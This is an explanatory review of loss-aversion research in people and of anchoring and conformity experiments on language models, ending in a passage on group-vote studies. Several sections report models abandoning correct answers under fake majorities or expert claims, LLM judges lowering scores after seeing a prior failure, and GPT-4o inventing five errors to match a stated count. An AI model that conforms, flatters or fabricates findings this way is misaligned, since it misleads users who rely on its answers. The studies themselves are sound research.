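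It is hard to say whether a student who comes to believe the majority is being unreasonable. People who judge these lines alone are wrong less than 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, six people will almost never choose the same wrong line, so a student who disagrees with all six has good reason to doubt his own judgment. His answer seems absurd to us partly because we know the others are confederates. He has less reason to trust the majority when its error is obvious, but Asch found that some people gave in even when the lines differed by seven inches.

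The bias is easier to establish when people know that the majority's answers carry no information, for instance because someone drew them at random, or when people discard strong evidence of their own, as the hiker with the map would if she took path A. Copied answers add no evidence, so someone who knows that most of a majority copied, and still moves as far towards it as if everyone had answered independently, is giving too much weight to the number of people.

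## Loss aversion in people

Researchers infer loss aversion from the pattern of a person's choices, because a refused bet, unlike an answer in Asch's line experiments, can't be checked against a measurement. Their estimate depends on which bets they offer and how they convert the choices into a number.

### The value function

In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than by their total wealth. The reference point is usually what they have now, but it can also be what they expected to have. An employee who counted on a $1,000 bonus and receives $600 may feel that she has lost $400.

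People also respond less to each extra dollar the further they are from the reference point, which Kahneman and Tversky call diminishing sensitivity. The difference between winning $10 and winning $20 feels larger than that between winning $1,010 and winning $1,020, and the same goes for losses. Finally, the curve that relates money to value is steeper for losses than for gains, which is how the theory represents loss aversion.

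Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the curve an exact form:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 produces the diminishing sensitivity, and 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient, λ. Both numbers are medians from an experiment with 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between bets on a computer in three one-hour sessions. Each student received $25 regardless of their choices, because Tversky and Kahneman had found that paying people according to what they chose made little difference. Tversky and Kahneman put more weight on the general pattern than on the exact numbers, but economists used 2.25 as the typical value for decades.

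For the coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100, the expected value of $5 favours accepting. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, the gain has a value of 110^0.88, or about 62.6, and the loss has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88, or about −129.5. With equal weights on the two outcomes, the flip is worth

½ × 62.6 − ½ × 129.5 ≈ −33.4

Refusing is worth 0, so someone with this curve refuses. The gain would have to reach 100 × 2.25^(1/0.88), or about $251, to make the flip acceptable.

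When Tversky and Kahneman asked the students how large a gain would make up for an even chance of losing $100, the median answer was $202. This is less than the fitted curve predicts, because the curve summarises dozens of choices by each student and doesn't reproduce every one.

### Loss aversion and risk aversion

Both loss aversion and risk aversion lead people to refuse bets. Standard economics attributes risk aversion to each extra dollar being worth less to a person than the last. Logarithmic utility, one version of this explanation, can't explain why someone of ordinary means would refuse the $110 flip, and the economist Matthew Rabin showed that other versions have problems too. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) cites his argument as applied to a bet to win $11 or lose $10, but it applies equally to the $110 flip.

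Suppose a woman would refuse the flip however rich or poor she was, purely because extra money matters less to richer people. The $110 above her current wealth must then be worth no more to her than the $100 below it. So a dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most 100/110, or 10/11, of a dollar at the bottom. She would refuse at any level of wealth, so the value of a dollar falls by at least as much over the next $210, and the next. In dollars at their present value to her, even an unlimited prize is worth no more than

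210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = $2,310

As her wealth falls, each dollar becomes more valuable to her at the same rate. Losing $1,680, or eight steps of $210, lowers her utility by the equivalent of at least $2,400. She would therefore refuse a coin flip that lost her $1,680 on tails, even if heads paid a billion dollars.

Hardly anyone is that cautious. Loss aversion does not imply such caution, because the reference point moves with a person's wealth, so the curve is always steeper below what she has now. Someone with Tversky and Kahneman's curve refuses the $110 flip at any level of wealth, but would risk $1,680 on a flip for a prize of more than about $4,200.

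Rabin's argument doesn't prove that loss aversion is the reason people refuse small bets. It also matters only if people do refuse them, and some later experiments suggest they don't.

Tversky and Kahneman's students provided more direct evidence. They compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger amount. The median student wanted the larger amount to be $112, which is $62 more gain in return for $30 more loss. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every outcome, so that no one could lose anything. The median student then wanted only $29 more on the better outcome in return for $30 less on the worse one. The size of the risk had barely changed, so a general dislike of risk can't easily explain why students wanted only about half as much extra money for taking it. In a second pair of bets with larger amounts, removing the losses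 reduced the ratio of the increase in the better outcome to the decrease in the worse one from 2.01 to 1.35.

### The endowment effect

The other classic evidence for loss aversion is the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more when selling it than when buying it. In the best-known experiments, Kahneman and his colleagues gave some participants a mug, and the owners wanted roughly twice as much money for it as other participants would pay. Loss aversion explains this if owners see giving up the mug as a loss and buyers see getting one as a gain.

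The main rival explanation is inertia. According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), the researcher David Gal came to suspect that most participants didn't care much about the mugs. Someone who vaguely values a mug at between $3 and $6, and trades only when it's clearly worth the trouble, will sell for more than $6 and buy for less than $3, even if she has no particular dislike of losing things. In *The case against loss aversion*, Collins (2019) notes that inertia could also explain status quo bias, the tendency to keep existing arrangements.

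Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, tested the same 400 people for the endowment effect and for loss aversion over money. Participants asked for an average of 4.28 experimental dollars when selling a lottery ticket but offered only 2.47 when buying one, which is an endowment effect. But 52% accepted a coin flip to win or lose $6, so there was no sign of loss aversion over money. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.17.

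The ticket had a 1% chance of winning 20 experimental dollars, so its expected value was 0.20, but even the buyers offered more than ten times that. Some participants may have misunderstood the task, and researchers have proposed such misunderstanding as another explanation for the endowment effect.

### The dispute over size

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles for *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*. Their sources included laboratory experiments, surveys, stock prices and television game shows. The mean was 1.955, not far from the figure for the 25 students, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. In the working-paper version, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) reported that about 94% of the estimates were above 1. The median was 1.69, lower than the mean because some very high estimates pulled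 the mean up.

Walasek, Mullett and Stewart were more selective, using only published experiments that involved mixed gambles and had raw data available. They fitted the same model to all of the data instead of averaging the published figures. Their 19 estimates, from 17 articles, averaged 1.31, and only six showed statistically significant loss aversion.

Yechiam and Zeif then reanalysed Brown's data in *Loss aversion is not robust* (2025). *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports that λ was only 1.07, not significantly different from 1, for bets with equal-sized gains and losses that did not come in a set order.

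Without diminishing sensitivity, the averages from Brown's and Walasek's teams are high enough for people to refuse the $110 flip, while Yechiam and Zeif's is just below the 1.1 needed. But these averages cover different sets of bets, and the underlying disagreement is about which bets are a fair test of loss aversion.

### How the bets affect the answer

Researchers often measure λ by offering a list of bets with the same gain and steadily larger losses. In one list from a 2020 study by Mrkva, Johnson, Gächter and Herrmann, participants could win 6 euros or lose 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. The loss is smaller than the gain in most of these bets, so anyone who refuses about half of them looks loss-averse, even if they are just being careless or trying to seem moderate. Another of their lists offered a gain of $100 against losses of $10 to $100. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that people who accepted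 or refused these bets at random would have an average λ of about 3.5.

The order can matter too, because people may treat a rising list like a multiple-choice exam and accept only the best bet. Zeif and Yechiam tested these possibilities by varying the lists, with about 400 online participants in each experiment. The bets were hypothetical except where noted in the table.

| Gain | Losses offered | Order | Accepted the bet with equal gain and loss | Mean λ |
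|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $2 to $7 | Increasing or random | 23% | 1.59 increasing, 1.32 random |
| $6 | $4 to $8 | Random | 51% | 0.92 |
| $6, real money | $4 to $8 | Random | 69% | 0.64 |
| $40 | Centred on $40 | Random | 35% | 1.16 |
| $100 | Centred on $100 | Random | 34% | 1.64 |

The first two rows both include a flip to win or lose $6, but more than twice as many people accepted it when the losses on the list were balanced around the gain. Wording had a smaller effect. The mean λ in the second row was 1.00 when people could "accept" or "reject" each bet and 0.84 when they chose between the bet and getting nothing.

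Walasek and Stewart had found something similar by changing the range of amounts. Loss aversion appeared when gains went up to $40 and losses only up to $20, and disappeared when both had the same range. People may judge an amount partly by comparing it with the others on offer. If so, a $15 loss would seem larger than a $15 gain when losses go up to only $20 and gains go up to $40.

Stake size affected choices even when the lists were balanced. In the experiment with $40 bets, Zeif and Yechiam also offered smaller ones, and 64% of participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing $10. At $20 they were evenly split. This is hard to reconcile with the usual form of prospect theory, which multiplies losses of every size by the same λ.

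Refusing a bet with equal gains and losses is weak evidence of loss aversion on its own, because the bet's expected value is zero and even slight risk aversion is enough reason to refuse it. At higher stakes, participants came closest to an even split between accepting and refusing when they could win $100 or lose $70, which is better evidence of loss aversion. Someone with logarithmic utility would accept that bet if their total wealth were more than $233, so ordinary risk aversion is an unlikely explanation.

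The real-money result also needs some caution because Zeif and Yechiam gave participants $8 to cover possible losses. Someone who didn't yet think of the $8 as their own might have seen losing $6 as winning only $2.

### How the fitting method affects the answer

Researchers can get different values of λ from identical answers. If a student will risk losing $100 only for a chance to win at least $202, λ is 2.02 if value rises in a straight line with money, but 1.86 if it follows a curve with an exponent of 0.88. The problem remains even with long lists of bets. If a person who could win $6 accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5, the method in Zeif and Yechiam's experiments gives a λ of 1.2, while the one Yechiam and Tarabeih use gives 1.35.

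Brown and colleagues point out that when researchers let gains and losses have different exponents, λ depends on the unit in which the amounts are measured. Suppose a man is just willing to risk $100 to win $200, and his exponents are 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses. In dollars, his λ is 200^0.8 / 100^0.9, or about 1.10. In cents, it is 20,000^0.8 / 10,000^0.9, or about 0.69. The same choice therefore counts as loss aversion in dollars and as the opposite in cents.

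Abburu, Agarwal and Mukherjee (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Loss Aversion Estimates across Modeling Approaches*, used four methods to estimate the loss aversion coefficient λ from the same choices by 686 people. The overall average was about 1.54, with a 95% interval from 1.12 to 1.96. The methods gave similar group medians but disagreed about individuals. Two methods ranked people almost identically, but the correlation between other pairs of rankings was as low as 0.40. The proportion of people with a λ above 1 also depended on the method. λ therefore seems more trustworthy for describing a group than an individual.

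Averaging λ across people can also distort the result. If one person counts losses twice as much as gains and another counts gains twice as much as losses, their λs are 2 and 0.5. The mean is 1.25, which looks like loss aversion, even though their biases are equal and opposite.

### The case for the defence

Mrkva and his colleagues answered earlier criticism by arguing that loss aversion is "alive and well", even for small amounts. In a very large sample, they found an average λ above 1 in all their studies of bets and investments, and above 2.25 in most. People with a higher λ also had a stronger endowment effect, with a correlation of 0.55, as we would expect if loss aversion caused both. Zeif and Yechiam obtained similar results for the bets when they used the original lists, so the disagreement isn't about whether the data are reproducible.

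Defenders can also argue that a balanced list is no more neutral than an unbalanced one, because someone who refuses half of a balanced list will get a λ near 1 however they feel about losses. To check this, Zeif and Yechiam examined participants who happened to see the bet with equal gains and losses first, before other amounts could influence them. If anything, these people were less loss-averse. Even among those who went on to see the rest of Mrkva's original amounts, 53% accepted the $6 bet when it came first.

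The defenders can also point out that Brown and colleagues found few features of the studies that were substantially correlated with λ. If λ depended mostly on the method of measurement, we might expect to see that across 150 articles. But those studies differ in many ways at once, which can hide the effect of any one feature. Zeif and Yechiam instead randomly assigned people to different orders and wordings. Their results are good evidence that people do not generally show loss aversion when only a few dollars are at stake. The case for loss aversion is much stronger at around $100, where Zeif and Yechiam also find it.

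### What "as loss-averse as people" means

There is no single human λ to compare a language model with, though researchers often use one. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2.25 and attributes it to experiments with 300 participants, but Tversky and Kahneman had 25. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) uses a human value of about 2 and concludes that models fall far below it. A model with a λ of 1.3 would be far below 2, but it would match Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's average and be more loss-averse than the people in Yechiam and Zeif's reanalysis.

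The comparison is even less reliable if researchers fit people's and models' choices differently. One of the analyses in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* uses separate exponents for gains and losses, so its values of λ could change if the same bets were stated in cents. To support a claim that a model is as loss-averse as people, researchers would need to offer both the same bets, with the same stakes, order and wording, and fit the same curve to their answers. They would also need to keep the human studies out of the prompt, since Yechiam and Tarabeih found that models became more or less loss-averse depending on which of these meta-analyses was in the prompt.

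## Irrelevant numbers in prompts: anchoring experiments on language models

Anchoring experiments on language models can closely follow those on people. With some models, researchers can read the probability of each possible answer instead of collecting guesses.

### One question, three prompts

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, took their questions from human anchoring studies. One control prompt is the question of how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. In the low-anchor version, the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 64" comes before the question. The high-anchor version uses 79 instead.

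The model doesn't have to write an answer. Owusu and Feldman list nine candidate ages between 64 and 79 and compute how probable the model finds each one as a continuation of the prompt. An answer made of more word fragments would be at a disadvantage, since every extra fragment lowers its total probability, so they average the log-probability over the fragments. They then rescale the nine results to add up to 1 and measure how much the anchor changed them, using the total variation distance:

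TVD = ½ × sum over all answers of |probability with anchor − probability without anchor|

Suppose that with the control prompt, the model gives the age of 78 a probability of 0.60 and 79 a probability of 0.10. With the high anchor, these become 0.45 and 0.25, and the probabilities of the other ages don't change. The distance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, so 15% of the total probability has moved from 78 to 79.

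This distance has no direction, so Owusu and Feldman also checked whether the average answer had moved towards the anchor. In base models it did at least 92% of the time. In models post-trained to follow instructions, it did 78–86% of the time for high anchors but only 50–64% for low ones. Random shifts would be towards the anchor 50% of the time, so some of the low-anchor shifts in those models may be caused by the odd sentence about a slot machine rather than by the number in it. High anchors also caused larger shifts overall.

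*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) likewise found that anchors mostly shifted answer probabilities towards the anchor value in six open-source models, though the size of the shift varied a lot between models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) traces such shifts to connections between a model's components.

### The SynAnchors benchmark

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison of models. The researchers built SynAnchors, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with 100 items. Sixty use the two-step design from human studies. For example, the researchers ask whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and then ask for the number in the same conversation. The other 40 put an unrelated statement before the question. In one, the model reads that a slot machine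 stopped on 114 before it is asked for a pelican's weight in kilograms.

Huang and colleagues asked each question 100 times per condition. They scored the two-step questions with Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring index, and counted a question as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference between high-anchor and low-anchor answers was statistically significant. For questions with unrelated numbers, they paired answers with and without the anchor, and counted a question as anchored if the average percentage change was statistically significant and above 20%.

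Across 11 models, the proportion of anchored questions ranged from 22% to about 61%. The table lists seven of these models, and the last two are reasoning models.

| Model | Average index, two-step questions | Two-step questions anchored | Unrelated-number questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
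| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

Larger models were generally less anchored. Unrelated numbers affected them much less than the two-step questions did, and random anchors are weaker in people too. Huang and colleagues put the usual human index at 0.4 to 0.6 and conclude that most models are anchored at least as much as people. This is true of six of the 11 models, but not of GPT-4o or either reasoning model.

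The scoring probably overstates the effect somewhat. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of the index, so a model that moves away from the anchor scores as if it had moved towards it. The percentage change has a similar problem. Suppose a model estimates a pelican's weight at 8 kilograms in half its answers and 12 in the other half, whether or not the prompt mentions a slot machine. If we pair its answers at random, half the pairs show no change, a quarter show a rise of 50% and a quarter a fall of 33%. The average size of the change is about 21%, which is over the cut-off even though the anchor had no effect. The significance test guards against this case, but with 100 pairs and this much scatter, a real shift of about 6% would pass both tests.

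### Telling the model to ignore the number

Telling a model to disregard the anchor doesn't work well. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports that Lou and Sun found persistent anchoring in the stronger GPT models they tested. Neither an instruction to ignore the hint nor one to reason step by step got rid of it.

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Asking the models to think carefully raised the proportion of anchored questions slightly in both. Supplying helpful background knowledge made no overall difference to Qwen but raised Llama's proportion from 34.7% to 50.5%. The best remedy for Llama was to have it set out its own standard for the answer first, which cut the proportion to 24.7%. In Qwen, the same remedy reduced anchoring on the two-step questions but increased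 it on those with unrelated numbers, so the overall proportion hardly changed.

Drawing attention to the anchor may work better than telling the model to ignore it. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), having models restate the anchor before answering lowered anchoring on all five questions. However, anchoring rose in one model, and the overall result was not statistically significant.

### Random numbers and reliable sources

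Huang and colleagues point out that Lou and Sun's hints included facts and expert opinions. This complicates the result, because an expert's opinion is evidence. It is reasonable for a model to move its answer towards that opinion, and probably a mistake not to.

Later experiments are designed to separate evidence from irrelevant numbers. According to Jhang, AnchorBench, which Borjigin and colleagues presented in 2026, distinguishes plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and tests several ways of putting an anchor in a prompt. Jhang's own experiment changes only the number's stated source, which is either an unrelated random-number generator or a "reliable reference source". The high anchor is 1.5 times the true answer, and the low anchor is the true answer divided by 1.5.

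Jhang measures the pull with a logarithmic version of the anchoring index, so that a question about grams and one about millions of people count equally:

index = [ln(estimate with high anchor) − ln(estimate with low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

If the true answer is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67. A model that answers 110 after the high anchor and 95 after the low one has an index of 0.147/0.811, or about 0.18. The index for the reliable source minus the index for random numbers measures how much the source affects the model's answers. If a model scores 0.6 for the reliable source and 0.1 for random numbers, most of the shift in its answers after seeing the reliable source's number is a sensible response to evidence. A model that scores 0.6 for both gives a random number as much weight as a reference work.

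However, a small difference isn't always a fault. Jhang notes that a model may reasonably ignore both numbers if it knows the right answer, since even the supposedly reliable one is wrong.

Jhang ran six model set-ups on 50 factual questions, and the set-ups differed in how they responded to the two sources. Random numbers had little average effect on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.039. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, had an index of about 0.95, so its estimates differed by almost as much as the random numbers did. This is a clear error because the prompt presented the number as irrelevant.

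Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them cut Qwen3-8B's index to 0.338 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.197. The stronger models' low scores are also less informative than they look. GPT-6.1 Sol and both set-ups of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered so many questions correctly in the preliminary round that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for them.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) directly compares known and unknown quantities, again with gpt-oss-120b. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, where the model roughly repeated the anchor. The paper gives equal weight to two explanations for this result, an extreme bias and the lack of any other information in the prompt. A person asked whether the population of a made-up town is above or below 4,000,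 and then asked to estimate it, might well say 4,000 too.

### Confidence and anchoring

Owusu and Feldman's experiment covers more of the range between known and invented quantities. They tested six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50 questions. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its top answer before seeing an anchor.

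More confident models moved less, with the total variation distance falling by about 0.04 for each standard deviation increase in confidence. Once Owusu and Feldman accounted for confidence, accuracy made no detectable difference, so a model confident in a wrong answer moved about as little as one equally confident in the right answer. The main results held up when the researchers extended the test to 99 questions.

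Some of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose there are only two possible answers and an anchor doubles the odds of the one nearer to it. If that answer had a probability of 0.40, its probability rises to 0.57, a shift of 0.17. If it had a probability of only 0.05, because the model was confident in the other answer, its probability rises to just under 0.10, a shift of less than 0.05. Confident models might therefore be just as sensitive to anchors, measured by the change in odds, while changing their answers less.

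The result is still useful in practice, because someone who doesn't know the right answers can use it to predict which answers an irrelevant number is likely to change. It also resembles the finding that people who felt they knew more about a subject showed less anchoring. Owusu and Feldman suggest that a trade-off between uncertainty and computation, like the one in Lieder's model of people, might explain their finding. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it doesn't vary how much computation the models do.

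### Do reasoning models anchor less?

Reasoning models had the lowest overall rates of anchoring in SynAnchors. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, also found reasoning models less prone to anchoring in simulated price negotiations, and suggested that long chains of reasoning reduce the effect. But in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, the reasoning version of a model was never less biased than the non-reasoning version.

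SynAnchors is weaker evidence that reasoning reduces anchoring than it first appears, because its two reasoning models are far larger than most of the others, and larger models did better anyway. The fairest comparison is probably with GPT-4o, a strong model that doesn't reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 25.0% of questions and GPT-4o on 27.3%. On the unrelated numbers, GPT-4o did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1.

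Huang and colleagues also looked at what DeepSeek-R1 wrote while reasoning. The model mentioned the anchor less often on questions where it wasn't anchored, which they take as a sign that other information had diluted the anchor's influence. But relying on a number could also make a model more likely to mention it.

Reasoning should help most when the model has related facts to work from. A model that can't recall the weight of a pelican can estimate it by comparison with a goose, but it has no basis for estimating the population of an invented town. So both sides may be right about the tasks they tested. It also matters whether developers trained the model to reason or researchers only prompted it to think step by step, as Lou and Sun did.

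### Why results differ between experiments

The same model can show almost no anchoring in one test and strong anchoring in another. The index for gpt-oss-120b was about 0 on known facts and about 1 on invented quantities, so a single anchoring score for this model would mostly reflect the mix of questions. Experiments also measure anchoring differently. SynAnchors counts questions that pass a threshold, Jhang measures a ratio of estimates, and Owusu and Feldman measure shifts in probability that might never change the answer a user sees.

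Smaller design choices can also change a study's conclusions. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates this by crossing nine models with three kinds of instructions, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment. A researcher who tried several and published only the most striking could report a large effect or none, so there is good reason to fix the design in advance, as Jhang did.

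### Prices, scores and error counts

Several experiments put the anchor into a task closer to real work, but all of them are simulations. The researchers wrote the scenarios or inserted the numbers themselves, and none observed how often anchoring occurs in a system that people use.

Takenami and colleagues had one model play a seller in negotiations, with instructions to exploit anchoring. The anchors influenced models as they do people, and a model's assigned personality did not correlate significantly with its susceptibility. But an asking price carries some information, so part of this influence may have been reasonable.

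*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* tested five models in a pricing scenario, with 20 runs per condition. The anchoring index was 13.12% for GPT-4o and 5.67% for GPT-4.5. The other three models gave the same price every time, whatever the anchor, but the anchor could still have shifted the probabilities by too little to change their answers.

#### Judges that see an earlier score

Developers often use a language model as a judge to score another model's output. If a text fails and is revised, the judge's prompt may still include the earlier score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how an earlier score affects the new one, using eight models and 20 texts of moderate to good quality. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the anchored condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave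 an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and just under 4.

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in the anchored condition. Scores fell by an average of 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1. Only Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. The proportion of passing scores fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. The experiment produced more than 185,000 usable scores, but they all concern the same 20 texts, so Kapetanovic and colleagues based their margins of error on the variation between texts. The effect was much weaker for code reviews than for summaries, creative writing or factual answers.

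It isn't clear that the number itself caused the effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues examined the score probabilities of selected models and found that adding the block of information about the earlier attempt changed them markedly, but varying the previous score within the failing range made comparatively little further difference. Ordinary anchoring would predict a lower score after a 1 than after a 3.5. The judges may instead have been responding to the information that an earlier version had failed. They had no information showing that the score was random, and a previous failure would normally be some evidence about a text, though a judge that is supposed to assess it independently shouldn't use that evidence.

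Another test used industry data labelled by human reviewers and gave the judge an earlier label instead of a score. Wrong earlier labels prevented 48% of error corrections and turned about 10% of correct judgements into wrong ones. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the earlier information reduced the effect on numerical scores, although the warning improved accuracy on the industry data.

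#### Finding as many errors as the prompt says

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages, each with three to seven errors. Yang told the models in some prompts that the passage had "exactly" two more errors than it did, and in others that it had two fewer. The stated numbers were therefore four apart, and the counts from the two GPT models and two Claude models differed by 3.3 to 3.7 on average between the two kinds of prompt. The two Gemini models' counts differed by about 0.2 or less, but these models also missed many errors under every prompt, so Yang doesn't treat this as a sign that they are more robust.

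In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one of them when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt said there were six, the model reported the same error and made up five more.

This effect is much larger than most of the others, but it's also the hardest to call anchoring. A user who states that a text has exactly six errors gives the model information, and arguably an instruction, and Yang says the experiment can't separate anchoring from following instructions or copying the number. The experiment does show a problem with grading proofreaders by how many errors they report. When it wasn't given a number, GPT-5.4 tended to report far too many errors. Telling it that there were two more errors than there really were raised its score for the number of errors from 0.58 to 0.82, while its score for locating them fell from 0.20 to 0.17.

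## Reported majorities in prompts: bandwagon experiments on language models

Researchers test the bandwagon effect in language models in two main ways. In one, based on Asch's line experiments, they ask a model a question, show it several other participants' answers, and ask again. In the other, they tell a model judge that, say, 90% of people prefer one of two answers, then have it compare them. Researchers usually invent the participants and percentages and have them support the worse answer.

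### Asch's experiment as a written dialogue

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, first asked a model each question without showing it other participants' answers. For factual questions, they kept only the ones it answered correctly. They then asked again in a prompt where the model was the last of up to ten participants and all the others had given the same wrong answer. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each both as a base model and after post-training to follow instructions.

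All the models conformed to some extent, on questions of opinion as well as fact, and larger groups had more influence. When the other participants gave randomly chosen wrong answers instead of agreeing with each other, Llama-3-8B's accuracy hardly changed, so the dialogue format alone didn't cause the conformity. The post-trained versions conformed less than the base models, though the difference was small in the two models that conformed little anyway.

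Some of the results resemble those from people. Models conformed more on questions where they had been less confident when answering alone. Across 57 exam subjects, the correlation between Llama-3-8B's accuracy and its conformity was −0.78. An extra participant who gave a different wrong answer reduced conformity, as the mistaken dissenter did in Asch's experiment. Confident phrasing such as "I am sure it is Kings" increased conformity. Hesitant phrasing reduced it in two models but increased it in the other two. The increase is odd because an unsure participant's answer is weaker evidence.

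The effect of unanimity varies by model. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six agents to three. But in another version of the test, Qwen2-72B's rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when one of the six agents dissented.

Wording also had a large effect. Zhu and colleagues replaced the list of individual answers with one sentence in which an organiser reported that all the previous participants had chosen option B. The majority was the same, but the models conformed much less. Zhu and colleagues think the list draws too much of the model's attention to the repeated answer. If so, some apparent conformity may be a reaction to repeated text.

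### Deleting the speaker

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested whether conformity requires a group. Six models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, answered questions from seven datasets. Hu and Qu then added the model's first answer and six lines of text to the prompt and asked again. In the main conditions, all six lines gave the same wrong answer, the one the model had ranked as most plausible after the correct one. Some versions attributed the lines to people. In the version without a speaker, each line read "The answer is B."

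| Text added before the second answer | Correct answers dropped |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Lines giving an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from named people in a conversational tone | 66.8% |
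| Wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Compared with a plain request to double-check, the expert panel made models drop an extra 69.1% of their correct answers. With no speaker named, the figure was 56.2%, about four-fifths as much. Attributing the lines to numbered people had slightly less effect than naming no speaker. The effect also didn't depend on exact repetition, since models changed 65.9% of correct answers when the lines were paraphrased, or on the wrong answer being plausible, since they changed 60.7% when it was picked at random.

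The numbered people may have had less influence than the bare statement because the model took "The answer is B" as information from whoever wrote the prompt, but "Person 3: The answer is B" as only one person's opinion. A student who found the bare statement printed on an exam paper could reasonably take it for part of the answer key.

Hu and Qu also suggest that models treat the lines as evidence, which would make most of the effect informational rather than normative influence. In a separate test on two of the models, they used the same lines but varied a short description of where the lines came from. The lines changed between 85% and 99% of correct answers when the source was described as a person, a database, an expert or a retrieved reference, and 52% when it was described as an "unrelated random string". The lower figure supports the idea that models weigh the source. Changing a correct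 answer because of a random string is also the clearest error in the experiment, because such a string isn't evidence.

Two other results are harder to explain this way. When all six lines gave the correct answer, models still dropped a correct first answer in 25.7% of cases, more than twice as often as after a plain request to double-check. Extra text seems to make these small models change their answers even when it supports those answers. In a smaller test, models changed 91.6% of correct answers after one bare line and 74.7% after six identical lines, so repetition can't be the main cause in this experiment, though it may still play a role in Zhu's.

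Hu and Qu didn't test any frontier models, so their figures may not apply to those models. Within the Qwen family, the larger models were more susceptible, but the largest had only 7 billion parameters. The control is useful for any model, because without it an experimenter may attribute to the group an effect that the wrong answer would have had by itself.

### Do models follow a group to fit in?

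Hu and Qu's control shows that much of the effect occurs without a group, but a model might still respond to social pressure described in a prompt. Bito and colleagues tried to isolate this normative influence with a vote on which fruit to display in a room. The prompt places the model in a meeting of 20 people, gives it a private preference, such as an apple, and reports that several others prefer a banana. Two versions of the prompt give the same opinions, but in one everyone will see how each person voted, and in the other the ballot is secret.

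With four people disagreeing, four of the six models switched to the group's fruit more often when the ballot was public. GPT-5.1 didn't, but it switched much more often when the prompt said that the vote would count in a performance review. The review increased switching in five of the six models. Telling the models that they would keep working with the same people increased it in four, and Llama-3.1-70B couldn't show an increase because it already followed the group every time. For comparison, Bito and colleagues varied the evidence by stating that the others had seen the room's wall colour and lighting, which increased switching in five models too.

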